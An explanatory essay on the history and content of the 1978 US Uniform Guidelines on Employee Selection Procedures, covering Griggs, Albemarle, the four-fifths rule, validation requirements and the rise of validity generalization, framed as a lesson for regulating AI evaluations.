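# What the 1978 US rules on employment tests teach about writing AI evaluations into law

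## How the validity of hiring tests became a legal question

In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set out how an employer must justify a hiring test that screens out one race, sex or ethnic group much more than another. Psychologists were still working out how to tell whether a test works, and many later argued that the rules had frozen a young science. The agencies never revised the rules, and in 2026 the government began to withdraw them. Lawmakers now face a similar problem with AI evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. They have begun to ask for these tests while researchers are still changing the methods.

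### What it means for a test to be valid

A selection test is any measure an employer uses to choose among people, such as a written reasoning test, a typing exercise, a scored interview, or even a diploma requirement. The test is valid to the extent that its scores support the conclusion the employer draws from them, usually that people with higher scores will do the job better. Validity therefore depends on the use as well as the test, so a typing test may be valid for choosing typists but not electricians.

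The most direct way to check a hiring test is to compare scores with job performance. In a predictive study, the employer tests applicants, hires some of them, and measures their work months later. In a concurrent study, the employer tests current workers and compares their scores with their current performance. A concurrent study is quicker, but current workers differ from applicants because the employer has already screened them and they have learned on the job. Both designs need a measure of performance, which psychologists call the criterion. It is often only a supervisor's rating, and if the ratings are careless, a good test can appear not to predict performance.

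Such a study produces a validity coefficient, the correlation between test scores and the performance measure, which runs from −1 to 1. Multiplying an applicant's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average, by the coefficient gives the best guess at that person's performance, measured the same way. The table applies this rule to an applicant one standard deviation above the average, who scored better than about 84% of applicants. It assumes that scores and performance both follow the normal bell curve.

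| Validity coefficient | Expected performance of that applicant | Chance that someone in the top half on the test is in the top half on the job | Share of the variation in performance that scores account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th percentile | 50% | 0% |
| .20 | 58th percentile | 56% | 4% |
| .50 | 69th percentile | 67% | 25% |

A test with a validity of .20 does little to predict how any one person will perform, but an employer who hires hundreds of people gains a small advantage, on average, with each hire. At .50 the test is far more useful, but a third of the people who score in the top half will still be in the bottom half on the job.

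### Title VII and the first testing guidelines

Before the 1960s, employers were largely free to choose their own hiring tests. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 changed that by forbidding employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. After long debate over two amendments on testing from John Tower, a Texas Republican, senators added a sentence to section 703(h) of the bill. It allowed employers to act on the results of a "professionally developed ability test" as long as the test was not "designed, intended or used to discriminate".

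This wording was open to interpretation. Some employers argued that they could use any test written by a professional, as long as they did not intend to exclude minorities, according to the four agencies' later account in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC's) *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978). The EEOC, which Congress created to administer Title VII, disagreed. It first told employers what it thought the law and good psychological practice required in a short pamphlet, *Guidelines on employment testing procedures* (1966). The government held that if a test screened out a higher proportion of minority applicants, the employer had to show that it fairly measured or predicted job performance, whatever the employer's intent. Without that evidence, the test did not count as "professionally developed." The Department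 of Labor took the same approach in 1968 for companies with federal contracts.

In 1970 the EEOC replaced its pamphlet with a longer, stricter text. Its definition of a test now covered scored interviews, application forms and educational requirements. The EEOC also told employers to report validity results separately for minority and nonminority workers wherever this was technically feasible. This requirement was based on differential validity, psychologists' term for the hypothesis that a test might predict performance for one group and not for another. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights had already told employers about this possibility in a 1968 booklet. Early studies seemed to support the hypothesis, but by 1973 newer research had cast serious doubt on it. Psychologists were still arguing about it in 1975, and the requirement remained.

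The EEOC had little power to enforce its guidelines. Under the 1964 act it could investigate a complaint and then try "conference, conciliation, and persuasion". Congress gave it real enforcement powers only in 1972. Whether employers had to take the guidelines seriously depended on how much weight judges gave them.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

The validity of hiring tests became a legal question through a dispute at a power plant in Rockingham County, North Carolina. Garrow (2014), in *Toward a Definitive History of Griggs v. Duke Power Co*, recounts how the Duke Power Company kept its Black workers in the labor department, the lowest-paid part of the plant. In 1955 the company began to require a high school education for any job above laborer. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it extended the diploma rule to laborers who wanted to transfer to better jobs. It also introduced the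 Wonderlic Personnel Test, a short test of general ability, and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. Thirteen Black laborers complained to the EEOC and then sued in October 1966. They listed the youngest, Willie Griggs, first on the complaint, presumably because he had the least to fear from being fired.

The workers lost at trial, and in January 1970 a divided appeals court upheld the tests and the diploma rule. On 8 March 1971 the Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", whatever the employer intended. A practice that shuts out Black workers is illegal unless the employer can show that it relates to job performance. The employer must show that each requirement has "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". Lawyers call the theory behind this ruling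 disparate impact. Personnel specialists use the term adverse impact for the fact that triggers it, a substantially lower selection rate for one group.

Critics have objected to both the Court's reading of the statute and its choice of case. Garrow cites a 1977 complaint by the legal scholar Donald Horowitz that the Court had settled the law of aptitude testing for every employer on the record of a company whose motives looked suspect. The complaint has some force, since a company that introduces tests on the day a discrimination law takes effect is hardly typical. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), arguing that "because of" in Title VII refers to motive and that the law should reach neutral practices only where they point to intentional discrimination. But Congress wrote disparate impact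 into the statute in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

As soon as Griggs was decided, an employer whose test had adverse impact needed evidence of validity that would stand up in court. But the justices had said little about how good the evidence had to be or who would set the standard.

### Albemarle and the half-day study

The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with this in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). Albemarle ran a paper mill with about 650 workers in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, and had reserved its skilled jobs for whites until 1964. Applicants for those jobs had to score 100 on the Beta Examination, supposedly a measure of nonverbal intelligence, and 18 on the Wonderlic. The company had taken the Wonderlic cutoff from a national norm and had never checked it against its own work. Some white workers already in skilled jobs could not pass, including one who had scored 8 on the Wonderlic.

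Four months before the trial, Albemarle hired an industrial psychologist to validate the tests. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a concurrent study, which plant officials carried out without his supervision. It covered 105 workers, four of them Black, in ten job groupings from near the top of the skilled lines. Two supervisors compared each worker with his coworkers and judged who did the better job. The psychologist then calculated the correlation between test scores and the supervisors' rankings in each grouping, and counted it as significant if chance would produce it no more than five times in a hundred. The correlation was significant in three groupings for the Beta and in seven for at least one form of the Wonderlic. The company used the two tests together, and together they had a significant correlation in two groupings.

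The trial judge thought this was enough. The Supreme Court did not, and it reached its conclusion by holding the study up against the EEOC's 1970 guidelines. The justices acknowledged that these were not formal regulations. They were nonetheless the enforcing agency's interpretation of the act, and so "entitled to great deference". Measured that way, the study failed on several counts:

- The results were a patchwork, and nobody had analyzed what skills the jobs required. Albemarle therefore had no basis for carrying a result from one job over to another.
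- The supervisors had no clear standard for their rankings, so nobody could say what aspect of performance the scores were supposed to predict.
- Most of the workers studied were near the top of their lines, while the company was using the tests to fill jobs near the bottom.
- The workers studied were experienced and almost all white. The applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and in many cases not white.

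Most of these objections would have occurred to any competent psychologist. The Court's inference that the uneven results showed real differences in what the jobs demanded is less secure. The 105 workers were spread over ten groupings, an average of about ten each, and in a group of ten a correlation has to reach roughly .6 to count as significant by the usual test. Even if the true validity had been .50 in every grouping, most of the groupings would have fallen short of .6. The uneven results may have reflected real differences between jobs or only small numbers, and the study had too few workers to determine which.

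### What psychologists knew in the mid-1970s

The Court's reading matched what most specialists then believed. For decades they had seen the same test produce a high coefficient at one company and a low one at another, for jobs that looked alike. They concluded that validity depended on unidentified features of each workplace. DeGeest and Schmidt (2011) date this belief, known as situational specificity, from about 1925 into the 1970s. It implied that evidence from one employer was of little use to the next, so each needed a local validation study, meaning a study of its own workers in its own jobs. Later research overturned the belief, but by then it had shaped the law.

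Local studies were hard to do well. Few employers had enough people in one job to give a stable correlation, and many had no reliable measure of performance. William Enneis, the EEOC psychologist who was the main drafter of the 1970 guidelines, testified that he knew of only three or four studies comparing scores with performance that met all of the guidelines' requirements. The one whose cost he knew covered about 200 bus drivers and cost about $400,000. Qualified researchers were also scarce. The American Psychological Association (APA) division for industrial psychologists, the forerunner of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), had about 1,400 members in 1975 and estimated that 200 to 300 people were qualified and available to run validation studies for employers.

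For professional guidance, psychologists looked to the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Tests*, which the APA had developed with two educational research bodies. The first edition under this name came out in 1974, revising a 1966 text. The *Standards* described three aspects of validity, which became the vocabulary of the law:

- Criterion-related validity is the statistical kind already described, a correlation between scores and performance.
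- Content validity means that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist.
- Construct validity means that the test measures an underlying trait, such as leadership ability, and that the job needs that trait.

Psychologists regarded these as related kinds of evidence. Construct validity was the least developed, and in 1975 the industrial psychologists declined to set out principles for its use in hiring because so little research existed.

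The 1974 *Standards* stated that they were a technical guide and not a law. They described the individual standards as ideals, some more important than others, and not as requirements that every study had to meet. Courts tended to overlook this distinction. Industrial psychologists complained in 1975 that judges were treating the *Standards* and the EEOC's guidelines as a checklist and throwing out sound studies for missing an item. Several appeals courts had read the 1970 guidelines as requiring a criterion-related study whenever one was feasible, although Enneis himself had testified that content validity was acceptable in suitable cases. In 1975 the guidelines still cited the APA's 1966 text, which the 1974 *Standards* had replaced, as the source for proper methods.

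### One text for four agencies

Employers also had to deal with several sets of rules at once, because the EEOC, the Department of Labor, the Department of Justice and the Civil Service Commission, which ran hiring for the federal government, all regulated employment tests. Fischer (2018), in *The Uniform Guidelines on Employment Selection Procedures*, describes enforcement as sporadic because each agency applied its own standards. Congress had set up a coordinating council in 1972 to sort out the overlap, and the council circulated drafts of a common text, but the EEOC and the other three agencies could not agree. By the end of 1976 there were two rival sets of federal guidelines, and the same test could satisfy one but not the other.

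The Carter administration pressed for a settlement. The agencies reached an initial agreement in the fall of 1977, published a draft on 30 December, and received comments from more than 200 organizations and individuals, including employers, civil rights groups, unions and the APA. They published the final text on 25 August 1978. They wanted the government to speak "with one voice" and to hold itself, as an employer, to obligations at least as demanding as those it placed on others. They also meant the text to represent the "professionally acceptable methods" of psychology, a phrase the Supreme Court had used in Albemarle.

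The EEOC and its partner agencies knew that those methods were changing. Their introduction to the guidelines described validation as "constantly changing as a set of concepts", and they expected people to interpret the guidelines in light of new professional circumstances. But an employer whose test had an adverse impact could not wait for psychologists to settle the methods. It had to defend the test by the methods in the guidelines, and a judge who was not a psychologist would decide whether it had succeeded. The nearly fifty years since the Uniform Guidelines were issued show what happens when a method that its own practitioners are still working out becomes the legal standard for compliance.

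## What the Uniform Guidelines require

Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer does not have to show that its hiring methods work unless they have an adverse impact. If the employer's hiring counts show that one race, sex or ethnic group has fared much worse than another, it must remove the difference, validate the method behind it, or justify that method in some other way that federal law accepts. The EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) has 18 sections and is mostly about validation. In March 1979 the agencies explained the text in 90 questions and answers, the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). They added three more in 1980, and all 93 appear in the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*. The rules were still in force in October 2026, when the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to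 rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The rules apply to governments, federal contractors, unions, employment agencies and most private employers with at least 15 workers. They cover any "selection procedure", which includes casual interviews and unscored application forms as well as written tests, but not recruiting.

### Counting selection rates

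An employer with more than 100 workers must calculate its selection rates for each job once a year. A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the employer hired. The employer compares the rates for men and women, and the rates for Black, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic and white applicants. It may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the local labor force. Smaller employers keep simpler records and need not make the calculation.

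The employer then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Under the four-fifths rule in section 4D, the agencies generally treat a ratio below .80 as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC gave the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios to the white rate are .85 for Black applicants, .80 for Hispanic applicants and .75 for American Indian applicants. A ratio of exactly .80 passes, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians.

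The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. The usual way to check whether chance could explain a gap between two rates is to calculate z, the gap divided by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the combined selection rate. A z above 1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The table compares a small employer with a large one.

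| Employer | Larger group hired | Smaller group hired | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 of 100 (50%) | 19 of 50 (38%) | .76 | Fails | 1.4 |
| Small, with one more hire | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | .80 | Passes | 1.2 |
| Large | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 2,100 of 5,000 (42%) | .84 | Passes | 9.3 |

The small employer fails because it hired six fewer people from the smaller group than equal rates would have given, and one more hire from that group would have let it pass. Chance would produce a gap this wide about one time in six. If an employer of this size treated both groups identically, the smaller group's hiring rate would fall below four-fifths of the other group's roughly one time in eight. The large employer passes even though it hired 400 fewer people from the smaller group than equal rates would have given, and chance cannot plausibly explain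 that gap.

Because the ratio can mislead in both directions, Section 4D allows the agencies to find adverse impact in a smaller difference that is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and to disregard a larger one that rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The large employer's gap would therefore probably count as adverse impact. The small employer's position is less clear. In one of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, for a ratio of .75. Hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white one would give Black applicants the higher rate, so the agencies would not ask for evidence of validity. The same swap at the small employer in the table would leave rates of 49% and 40%, so that employer would have to argue that its 69 hires count as small numbers under Section 4D.

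A significance test alone would have solved this problem, but most small employers would have escaped scrutiny whatever they did. When an employer hires few people, even a large real difference usually fails to reach significance. The agencies preferred a ratio that a personnel office could work out by hand. They called it a rule of thumb for directing their own attention to serious discrepancies, and "not intended as a legal definition". Auditors of AI hiring tools have since adopted the same ratio.

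The ratio also depends on whether one compares pass rates or failure rates. The EEOC imagined a rule against hiring anyone with an arrest record, which would exclude 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic whites. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of .94. But Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be excluded, and the agencies would call that adverse impact based on national figures. Neither the Uniform Guidelines nor the answers give a number for practical significance.

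The agencies apply the ratio first to the whole hiring process for a job, which they call the "bottom line". If that process has no adverse impact, they usually take no action over its individual steps. An employer whose written test screens out Black applicants at a higher rate can therefore make up the difference at a later stage without validating the test. The agencies chose this approach because their enforcement staff was limited. It did not settle whether such a test was legal, and an applicant who failed the test could still file a complaint and sue. The agencies also made exceptions for tests that kept earlier segregation in place, and for requirements that courts had already found unrelated to the job, such as minimum heights.

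### What an employer can do about adverse impact

Changing the procedure is often the cheapest way for an employer to resolve the problem. The EEOC confirmed that an employer may switch to a method without adverse impact instead of validating the old one. The new method should be "as job related as possible", but the agencies will not ask for proof. Even a test that predicted nothing would not have to be validated if every group passed it at the same rate. The agencies still encouraged employers to use valid tests, and noted that employers had economic reasons to do so.

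The Office of Legal Counsel objects that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group, and that employers cannot know whether their own practices do until they count. It concludes that race enters into nearly all hiring decisions. The point about counting is right, at least for employers with more than 100 workers, who must count every year. The point about adverse impact is weaker as a complaint about validation, because the four-fifths rule exists to screen out small differences.

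An employer that keeps its procedure will normally have to validate it. The Guidelines mention other justifications without developing them, though the agencies said they would consider evidence that a procedure was necessary for the safe and efficient operation of the business. An unscored interview is hard to validate because it produces no scores to correlate with anything. If it has adverse impact, the employer should remove the impact, change the interview so that it can be scored and then validate it, or find another legal justification.

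An employer cannot get a ruling on a test in advance. The agencies review validity evidence only during an investigation, alongside figures on how the employer uses the test and whom it screens out. The EEOC warned that studies begun just before a lawsuit had seldom been good enough. Waiting for a complaint was also risky because an employer who lost could owe back pay and the other side's legal fees. Section 5J lets an employer keep using a test while finishing a study if it already has substantial evidence that the test is valid. If the study then fails to support the test, Section 5J does not protect the employer from liability for having used it in the meantime.

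### What each kind of study demands

The Uniform Guidelines accept the three strategies described in the 1974 *Standards*: criterion-related, content and construct validation. Section 14 contains the technical requirements for each. Most of these requirements use the word "should", but section 16 defines it as referring to action "necessary to achieve compliance", while recognizing that users sometimes have alternatives.

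**Criterion-related studies.** The employer first decides whether a study is technically feasible. A study requires enough workers to produce a statistically significant result, a reasonable spread of test scores and job performance, and an unbiased way to measure performance. The employer does not have to hire people just to enlarge the sample. It then reviews the job and chooses performance measures. It can use production rates, errors, absences or length of service without a full job analysis if it shows that they matter to the job. Supervisors' ratings are acceptable, but the employer must keep the test scores from influencing them. The workers in the study should resemble the people who normally apply.

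The agencies generally treat a test as related to performance when the correlation between them is statistically significant at the same one-in-twenty level. Small employers can find this standard hard to meet. A study needs about 190 workers to have a four-in-five chance of finding a significant correlation if the test's true validity coefficient is .20, and about 30 if it is .50. The rules set no minimum coefficient, and a weak correlation can reach significance in a large enough sample, but the agencies said they would look closely at any test that combined a low coefficient with a large adverse impact.

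The employer should also study fairness where feasible. A test is unfair in this sense if one group scores lower but does the job just as well. If one group averages 40 and another 50, and they perform equally well on the job, some uses of the test will shut out people in the first group who could do the work. The agencies called fairness "a developing concept" and declined to choose among competing definitions. They accepted that small employers would rarely have enough workers in each group to study it, but they wanted other employers to look for unfairness routinely, whether or not they were likely to find any. They took this position although the related idea of differential validity was already in doubt.

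For a content study, the employer needs a job analysis that identifies the important work behaviors and their relative importance. The test should closely resemble the work in content, setting and difficulty. If the test measures knowledge, the employer must link each item to the work that requires it. Content studies do not suit skills that new workers will learn on the job.

Section 14C also bars employers from relying solely or primarily on content validity for a test "based upon inferences about mental processes", such as intelligence, aptitude, personality, common sense, judgment, leadership or spatial ability. The EEOC gave the example of a secretary who types and also decides which matters need immediate attention. An employer can defend a typing test as a sample of the work, but it needs other evidence for a test of "judgment". A test's content matters more than its label. An employer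 cannot defend a measure of "dependability" by content validity, but it can defend a check on whether applicants turned up on time in previous jobs.

The strategy also limits what an employer can do with the scores. Suppose a warehouse job requires lifting 50 pounds and nothing suggests stronger workers do the job better. The employer may reject people who cannot lift 50 pounds, but it may not rank the rest by how much they can lift. An employer could rank applicants for a typing pool by speed and accuracy, because the job consists almost entirely of typing.

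**Construct studies.** The agencies warned that gathering the evidence for this strategy was "both an extensive and arduous effort". Section 14D also calls for evidence from one or more criterion-related studies in the job or jobs in question. An employer can do without new evidence only if somebody has already done a suitable study elsewhere and the result meets the conditions for borrowing it.

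These rules can make it hard for a small employer to defend a test. If a company with 20 machinists uses a reasoning test that has adverse impact, it cannot defend the test as a sample of the job, because reasoning is a mental trait. It has too few machinists for a criterion-related study, which construct validation would also require. Unless it can show business necessity, it must either give up the test or find evidence elsewhere.

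### Using evidence from elsewhere

Section 7 allows an employer to rely on another organization's criterion-related study, or on studies in a test manual or journal, if it meets these conditions:

- The study satisfies the technical standards in section 14 and clearly shows that the test is valid.
- Workers in the two jobs "perform substantially the same major work behaviors", as shown by job analyses at both places.
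- The study includes evidence of fairness for each race, sex and ethnic group that is a significant factor in the borrower's labor market.
- No other differences between the two settings are likely to affect validity significantly.

The rules do not require a local validation study in every case, but an employer that borrows a study must analyze its own jobs and compare them with the jobs in the original study. The fairness condition allows an exception if the original study has no fairness evidence and the employer cannot feasibly produce its own. The employer may then use the test until other research shows unfairness or its own study becomes feasible.

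The last condition is the most open-ended. The EEOC stated that a test could be valid for a job in one place but not for the same job in another, because of differences in the work, the performance measures, the people studied "or other factors". The phrase "or other factors" is close to the theory of situational specificity. If an agency suspects some unnamed difference between two workplaces, the employer will find it hard to rule out.

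Employers can avoid some of the difficulty by pooling workers who do the same job in a cooperative study, which Section 8 encourages. If the study meets the technical standards, each participant can use the result without separate evidence of its own, unless something about its situation is likely to affect validity significantly. A company can also pool workers from several of its plants and combine jobs whose major work behaviors are substantially the same. For the company with 20 machinists, a study run through its trade association might be the only practical way to keep the test.

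Under Section 9, the agencies will "under no circumstances" accept the general reputation of a test, its author or its publisher as evidence that the test is valid. They specifically rule out promotional literature, testimonials, sellers' credentials, figures on how widely other employers use the test, and assumptions based on its name. Even a federal official's assurance that somebody has validated the test is not enough. The employer remains responsible for obtaining and checking the evidence, including when an outside agency does the testing.

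### Looking for alternatives and writing it all down

Under section 3B, even an employer with a valid procedure should look for alternatives as part of its validity study. If another procedure is about equally valid for the same purpose and has less adverse impact, the employer should use that one. In 1980 the EEOC described a reasonable search. The employer should start with test manuals and journal articles, list the procedures that have proved valid for similar jobs, and check whether any that are at least as valid as its own are likely to screen out fewer people from the affected group. If its own test has low validity and high adverse impact, and published research includes nothing better, it may have to look for unpublished studies too.

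Suppose Black applicants pass an employer's current test at half the white rate, but would pass an equally valid alternative at two-thirds of the white rate. The employer should switch, even though the new test also falls short of the four-fifths threshold. The same duty applies to how the employer uses a test. Ranking applicants by score usually produces more adverse impact than a pass mark, so an employer that wants to rank needs evidence that higher scorers do the job better.

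Once the study is complete, the employer need not search again until the study is out of date. But if a complainant or a civil rights group shows it a specific alternative, the employer must investigate that one. The challenger must then show that the alternative is about as valid and has less adverse impact. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also requires the challenger to prove an alternative, but it does not require employers to search for one beforehand.

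The employer must also document its work so that an investigator can judge it. Section 15 lists what a validity report should contain and marks some items "essential". If an essential item is missing, the agencies consider the report incomplete unless the employer shows that the information was beyond its control or irrelevant to the study. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 essential items for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. An employer that borrows criterion-related evidence must supply 11 further items. The office considers the requirements too complicated for ordinary employers to follow without a technical handbook.

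The counts are accurate, but they make the burden look somewhat more uniform than it is. Many items apply only in certain cases, such as when the employer groups jobs together, uses supervisors' ratings, or weights parts of a test differently. Others are facts that any competent report would include, such as the number of participants and the statistical methods. Some address faults in Albemarle's half-day study, including the requirements to attach the instructions given to raters and to justify any grouping of jobs. The requirements specific to discrimination law are heavier. The employer has to organize its statistics by race, sex and ethnic group, describe the alternatives it considered, and explain how it set any cutoff score.

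Section 15 makes one concession to older research. The agencies will accept a report from before 1978 if it satisfied the guidelines in force when the employer completed the study.

### The clauses that left room for change

The agencies wrote several passages into the rules to allow for new methods. The most important, in section 5A, names the three accepted strategies and provides that new ones "will be evaluated as they become accepted by the psychological profession". Section 14 begins its list of minimum standards by stating that they are not intended to prevent "the development and use of other professionally acceptable techniques". The restriction on construct validity lasts only "until such time as professional literature provides more guidance". Section 5C refers to textbooks and journals, as well as the 1974 *Standards*, as sources of accepted practice.

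In 1979, the EEOC explained that the rules recognized only three strategies because those represented the professional consensus at the time. If psychologists came to accept new strategies, or substantial changes to the old ones, the agencies would consider them and change the Guidelines "if necessary".

These commitments were real but vague. In section 5A, the agencies promise to evaluate a new strategy, but not to accept it. The section does not specify who will evaluate the strategy, how they will decide that the profession has accepted it, or how long an employer must wait for an answer. The clause in section 14 is more generous because it refers to the use of other techniques as well as their development. But it introduces several pages of detailed minimum standards, and an employer who relied on it would have to persuade an investigator or a judge that the technique was professionally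 acceptable. A long dispute followed over whether either clause covered the method that psychologists were then developing to replace local studies.

The agencies intended the Uniform Guidelines to be consistent with professional standards, but the EEOC also stated in the answers that enforcement staff would give precedence to the Guidelines if the two differed. An employer that followed newer, conflicting professional advice therefore did so at its own risk until the agencies revised the Guidelines. To do that, the agencies would have to agree again, and their first agreement had taken years.

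## Validity generalization and the evidence for it

The Uniform Guidelines, published in August 1978, allowed that a test could be valid for a job in one place but not for the same job in another. A psychologist at one of the agencies that issued them had already challenged that idea. In 1977, Frank Schmidt of the Civil Service Commission and John Hunter of Michigan State University proposed that most of the apparent differences in validity between workplaces were statistical accidents. Their method became known as validity generalization.

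Schmidt had distrusted small samples for years. According to the memorial biography *Frank L. Schmidt*, he used computer simulations in his doctoral research to test formulas that psychologists had fitted to samples of the usual size. These formulas predicted outcomes less well than ones that gave every factor equal weight. He came to think that his colleagues often drew conclusions their data could not support. He began working with Hunter during his first year on the Michigan State faculty, and they worked together until Hunter's death in 2002.

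### How much small studies vary by chance

Even if a test has exactly the same validity everywhere, studies of it will give different answers. Each study covers a limited number of workers, and a few high scorers who happen to do badly on the job can pull the correlation down. Statisticians call this sampling error. For a correlation, its variance is approximately:

sampling variance = (1 − r²)² / (N − 1)

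Here r is the true correlation and N is the number of workers in the study. Suppose a test has a true validity of .20 and an employer studies 68 workers, a typical number at the time. The sampling variance is (1 − .04)² / 67, or .0138, and its square root, .117, is the standard deviation of the results. About 95% of such studies would find a correlation between −.04 and .42. The table repeats this calculation for other study sizes and adds the chance that each would find a statistically significant correlation at the usual 5% level.

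| Workers in the study | Range containing 95% of results | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −.17 to .52 | 19% |
| 68 | −.04 to .42 | 38% |
| 190 | .06 to .33 | 79% |
| 500 | .11 to .28 | Over 99% |

Two employers with 68 workers each could therefore give the same test for the same job and find correlations of .38 and .02, even if the true validity were .20 at both. Before 1977 most psychologists would have concluded that the test worked at the first company but not at the second, and would have looked for a difference between the two jobs.

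The figure of .20 is realistic. In *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods*, Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993) give it as the typical average correlation in studies of employment tests. They argue that earlier psychologists did not understand how much sampling error alone could change a result, and wrongly believed that significance tests controlled for it.

The pattern also appears in real data, without any formula. The US Employment Service, which ran a national network of job offices with the states, used a set of 12 short tests called the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) to match people to jobs. A National Research Council committee later collected 755 validity studies of the battery. According to National Academies Press' *GATB Validities*, correlations for the cognitive part ran from below −.20 to above .70, and 52% fell between .11 and .30. In the 33 studies with more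 than 300 workers, no correlation was negative or above .50, and 85% fell between .11 and .30. If the tests worked much better in some workplaces than in others, the large studies should have disagreed much more than they did.

### Separating chance from real differences

Schmidt and Hunter's method estimates how much of the variation between studies is due to chance and treats the remainder as the most that real differences could explain. The simplest version corrects only for sampling error. *Hunter and Schmidt Method*, a page in the documentation for the statistics package metafor, explains how to run it. Suppose a set of studies covers one type of test in one type of job. The studies average 68 workers each, and their correlations have a standard deviation of .13.

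1. Average the correlations, giving larger studies more weight. Suppose the average is .20.
2. Square the standard deviation to get the observed variance: .13² = .0169.
3. Put the average correlation and the average sample size into the formula to find the variance that chance alone would produce: .0138.
4. Divide the chance variance by the observed variance. Sampling error explains .0138 / .0169, or about 81% of the variation.
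5. Subtract the chance variance from the observed variance. This leaves .0031, and its square root, .056, is the estimated standard deviation of true validity across workplaces.

The third step uses the average correlation because individual studies are unreliable. If the true value is .20, putting a study's result of .40 into the formula would understate its sampling variance by 23%, while putting in a result of zero would overstate it by only 9%. Schmidt and Hunter originally used each study's own result, and so underestimated the role of chance.

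The last step lets us estimate how low the validity might be in a new workplace. If true validities follow a bell curve, 90% of them lie above the average minus 1.28 standard deviations, which here is .20 − (1.28 × .056), or .13. Psychologists call this the 90% credibility value. The estimated true validities run from about .09 to .31, whereas the raw results would have run from about −.05 to .45, which suggests a test that is useless in some places and very good in others.

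If an employer has never studied the test, but its job and workers resemble those in the earlier studies, its best estimate of the validity is .20, and there is a 90% chance that the validity is above .13. Schmidt and Hunter presented their 1977 model in Bayesian terms, in which earlier studies supply a starting estimate and new evidence adjusts it. Suppose this employer then studied 68 of its own workers and found no correlation. Bayesian statistics would give that study a weight of about 19%, so the estimate would fall only from .20 to .16. The employer would need to study about 290 workers before its own result counted as much as the earlier research.

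The inference depends on the new workplace being similar to the old ones, and the calculation cannot be used to test that. The calculation is also unreliable when there are few studies, and can make workplaces look more alike than they are. Schmidt and colleagues describe a simulation by Spector and Levine in which chance was the only source of variation, so the calculation should have attributed 100% of the variance to sampling error. In sets of ten studies with 75 workers per study, it attributed an average of 125%.

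Schmidt and Hunter made two claims, and the evidence is stronger for the first. The first is that tests of mental ability have some useful validity in nearly every workplace, which requires only that the 90% credibility value be comfortably above zero. The second is that validity for a given type of job does not vary between workplaces at all, which requires the leftover spread to be zero. By 1993, psychologists widely accepted the first claim but were more reluctant about the second.

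### The first studies

In the 1977 paper, Schmidt and Hunter applied their model to four existing sets of validity coefficients. They concluded that some results would justify using a test in a new workplace "without carrying out a validation study of any kind". Where the results were less clear, the employer would still need a local study but could combine its findings with the earlier evidence.

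In 1980 Kenneth Pearlman, Schmidt and Hunter used the method on tests for clerical jobs, drawing on published and unpublished research. They could not explain all the variation between studies. Schmidt and colleagues attribute some of the remainder to problems that nobody could correct afterwards, such as typing errors, miscalculations and supervisors whose ratings reflected something other than performance. But even when the researchers corrected only for sampling error, the remaining variation was small enough for the tests to be useful in new settings.

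DeGeest and Schmidt use 16 studies of one clerical test as an illustration, and it is an unusually clear case. Each study covered between 30 and 323 workers from a different organization. The correlations ranged from .02 to .39 and averaged .20, and only half were statistically significant. Sampling error explained 98% of the variation in the correlations.

Hunter's much larger analysis of the GATB combined 515 studies that the Employment Service carried out between 1945 and 1980, covering 38,620 workers. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, report that 425 of the studies measured performance on the job and 90 measured success in training. Hunter combined the battery's scores into three general abilities and sorted the jobs into five families, mainly by complexity. The table gives the average correlation in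 each family before any corrections.

| Type of work | Cognitive ability | Perceptual ability | Psychomotor ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up machines and precision work | .34 | .35 | .19 |
| Feeding and unloading machines | .13 | .15 | .35 |
| Synthesizing information | .30 | .21 | .13 |
| Analyzing, compiling or computing | .28 | .27 | .24 |
| Copying or comparing | .22 | .24 | .30 |

Cognitive scores predicted performance least well in the simplest machine jobs, where psychomotor ability (coordination and dexterity) predicted it best. Validity therefore varied with the type of work, but Hunter concluded that an employer could allow for this by placing a job in one of five broad families, without studying it separately. After correcting for unreliable performance measures and for the narrow range of scores among people already hired, he estimated the average validity of cognitive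 ability at .45 for job performance and .54 for training.

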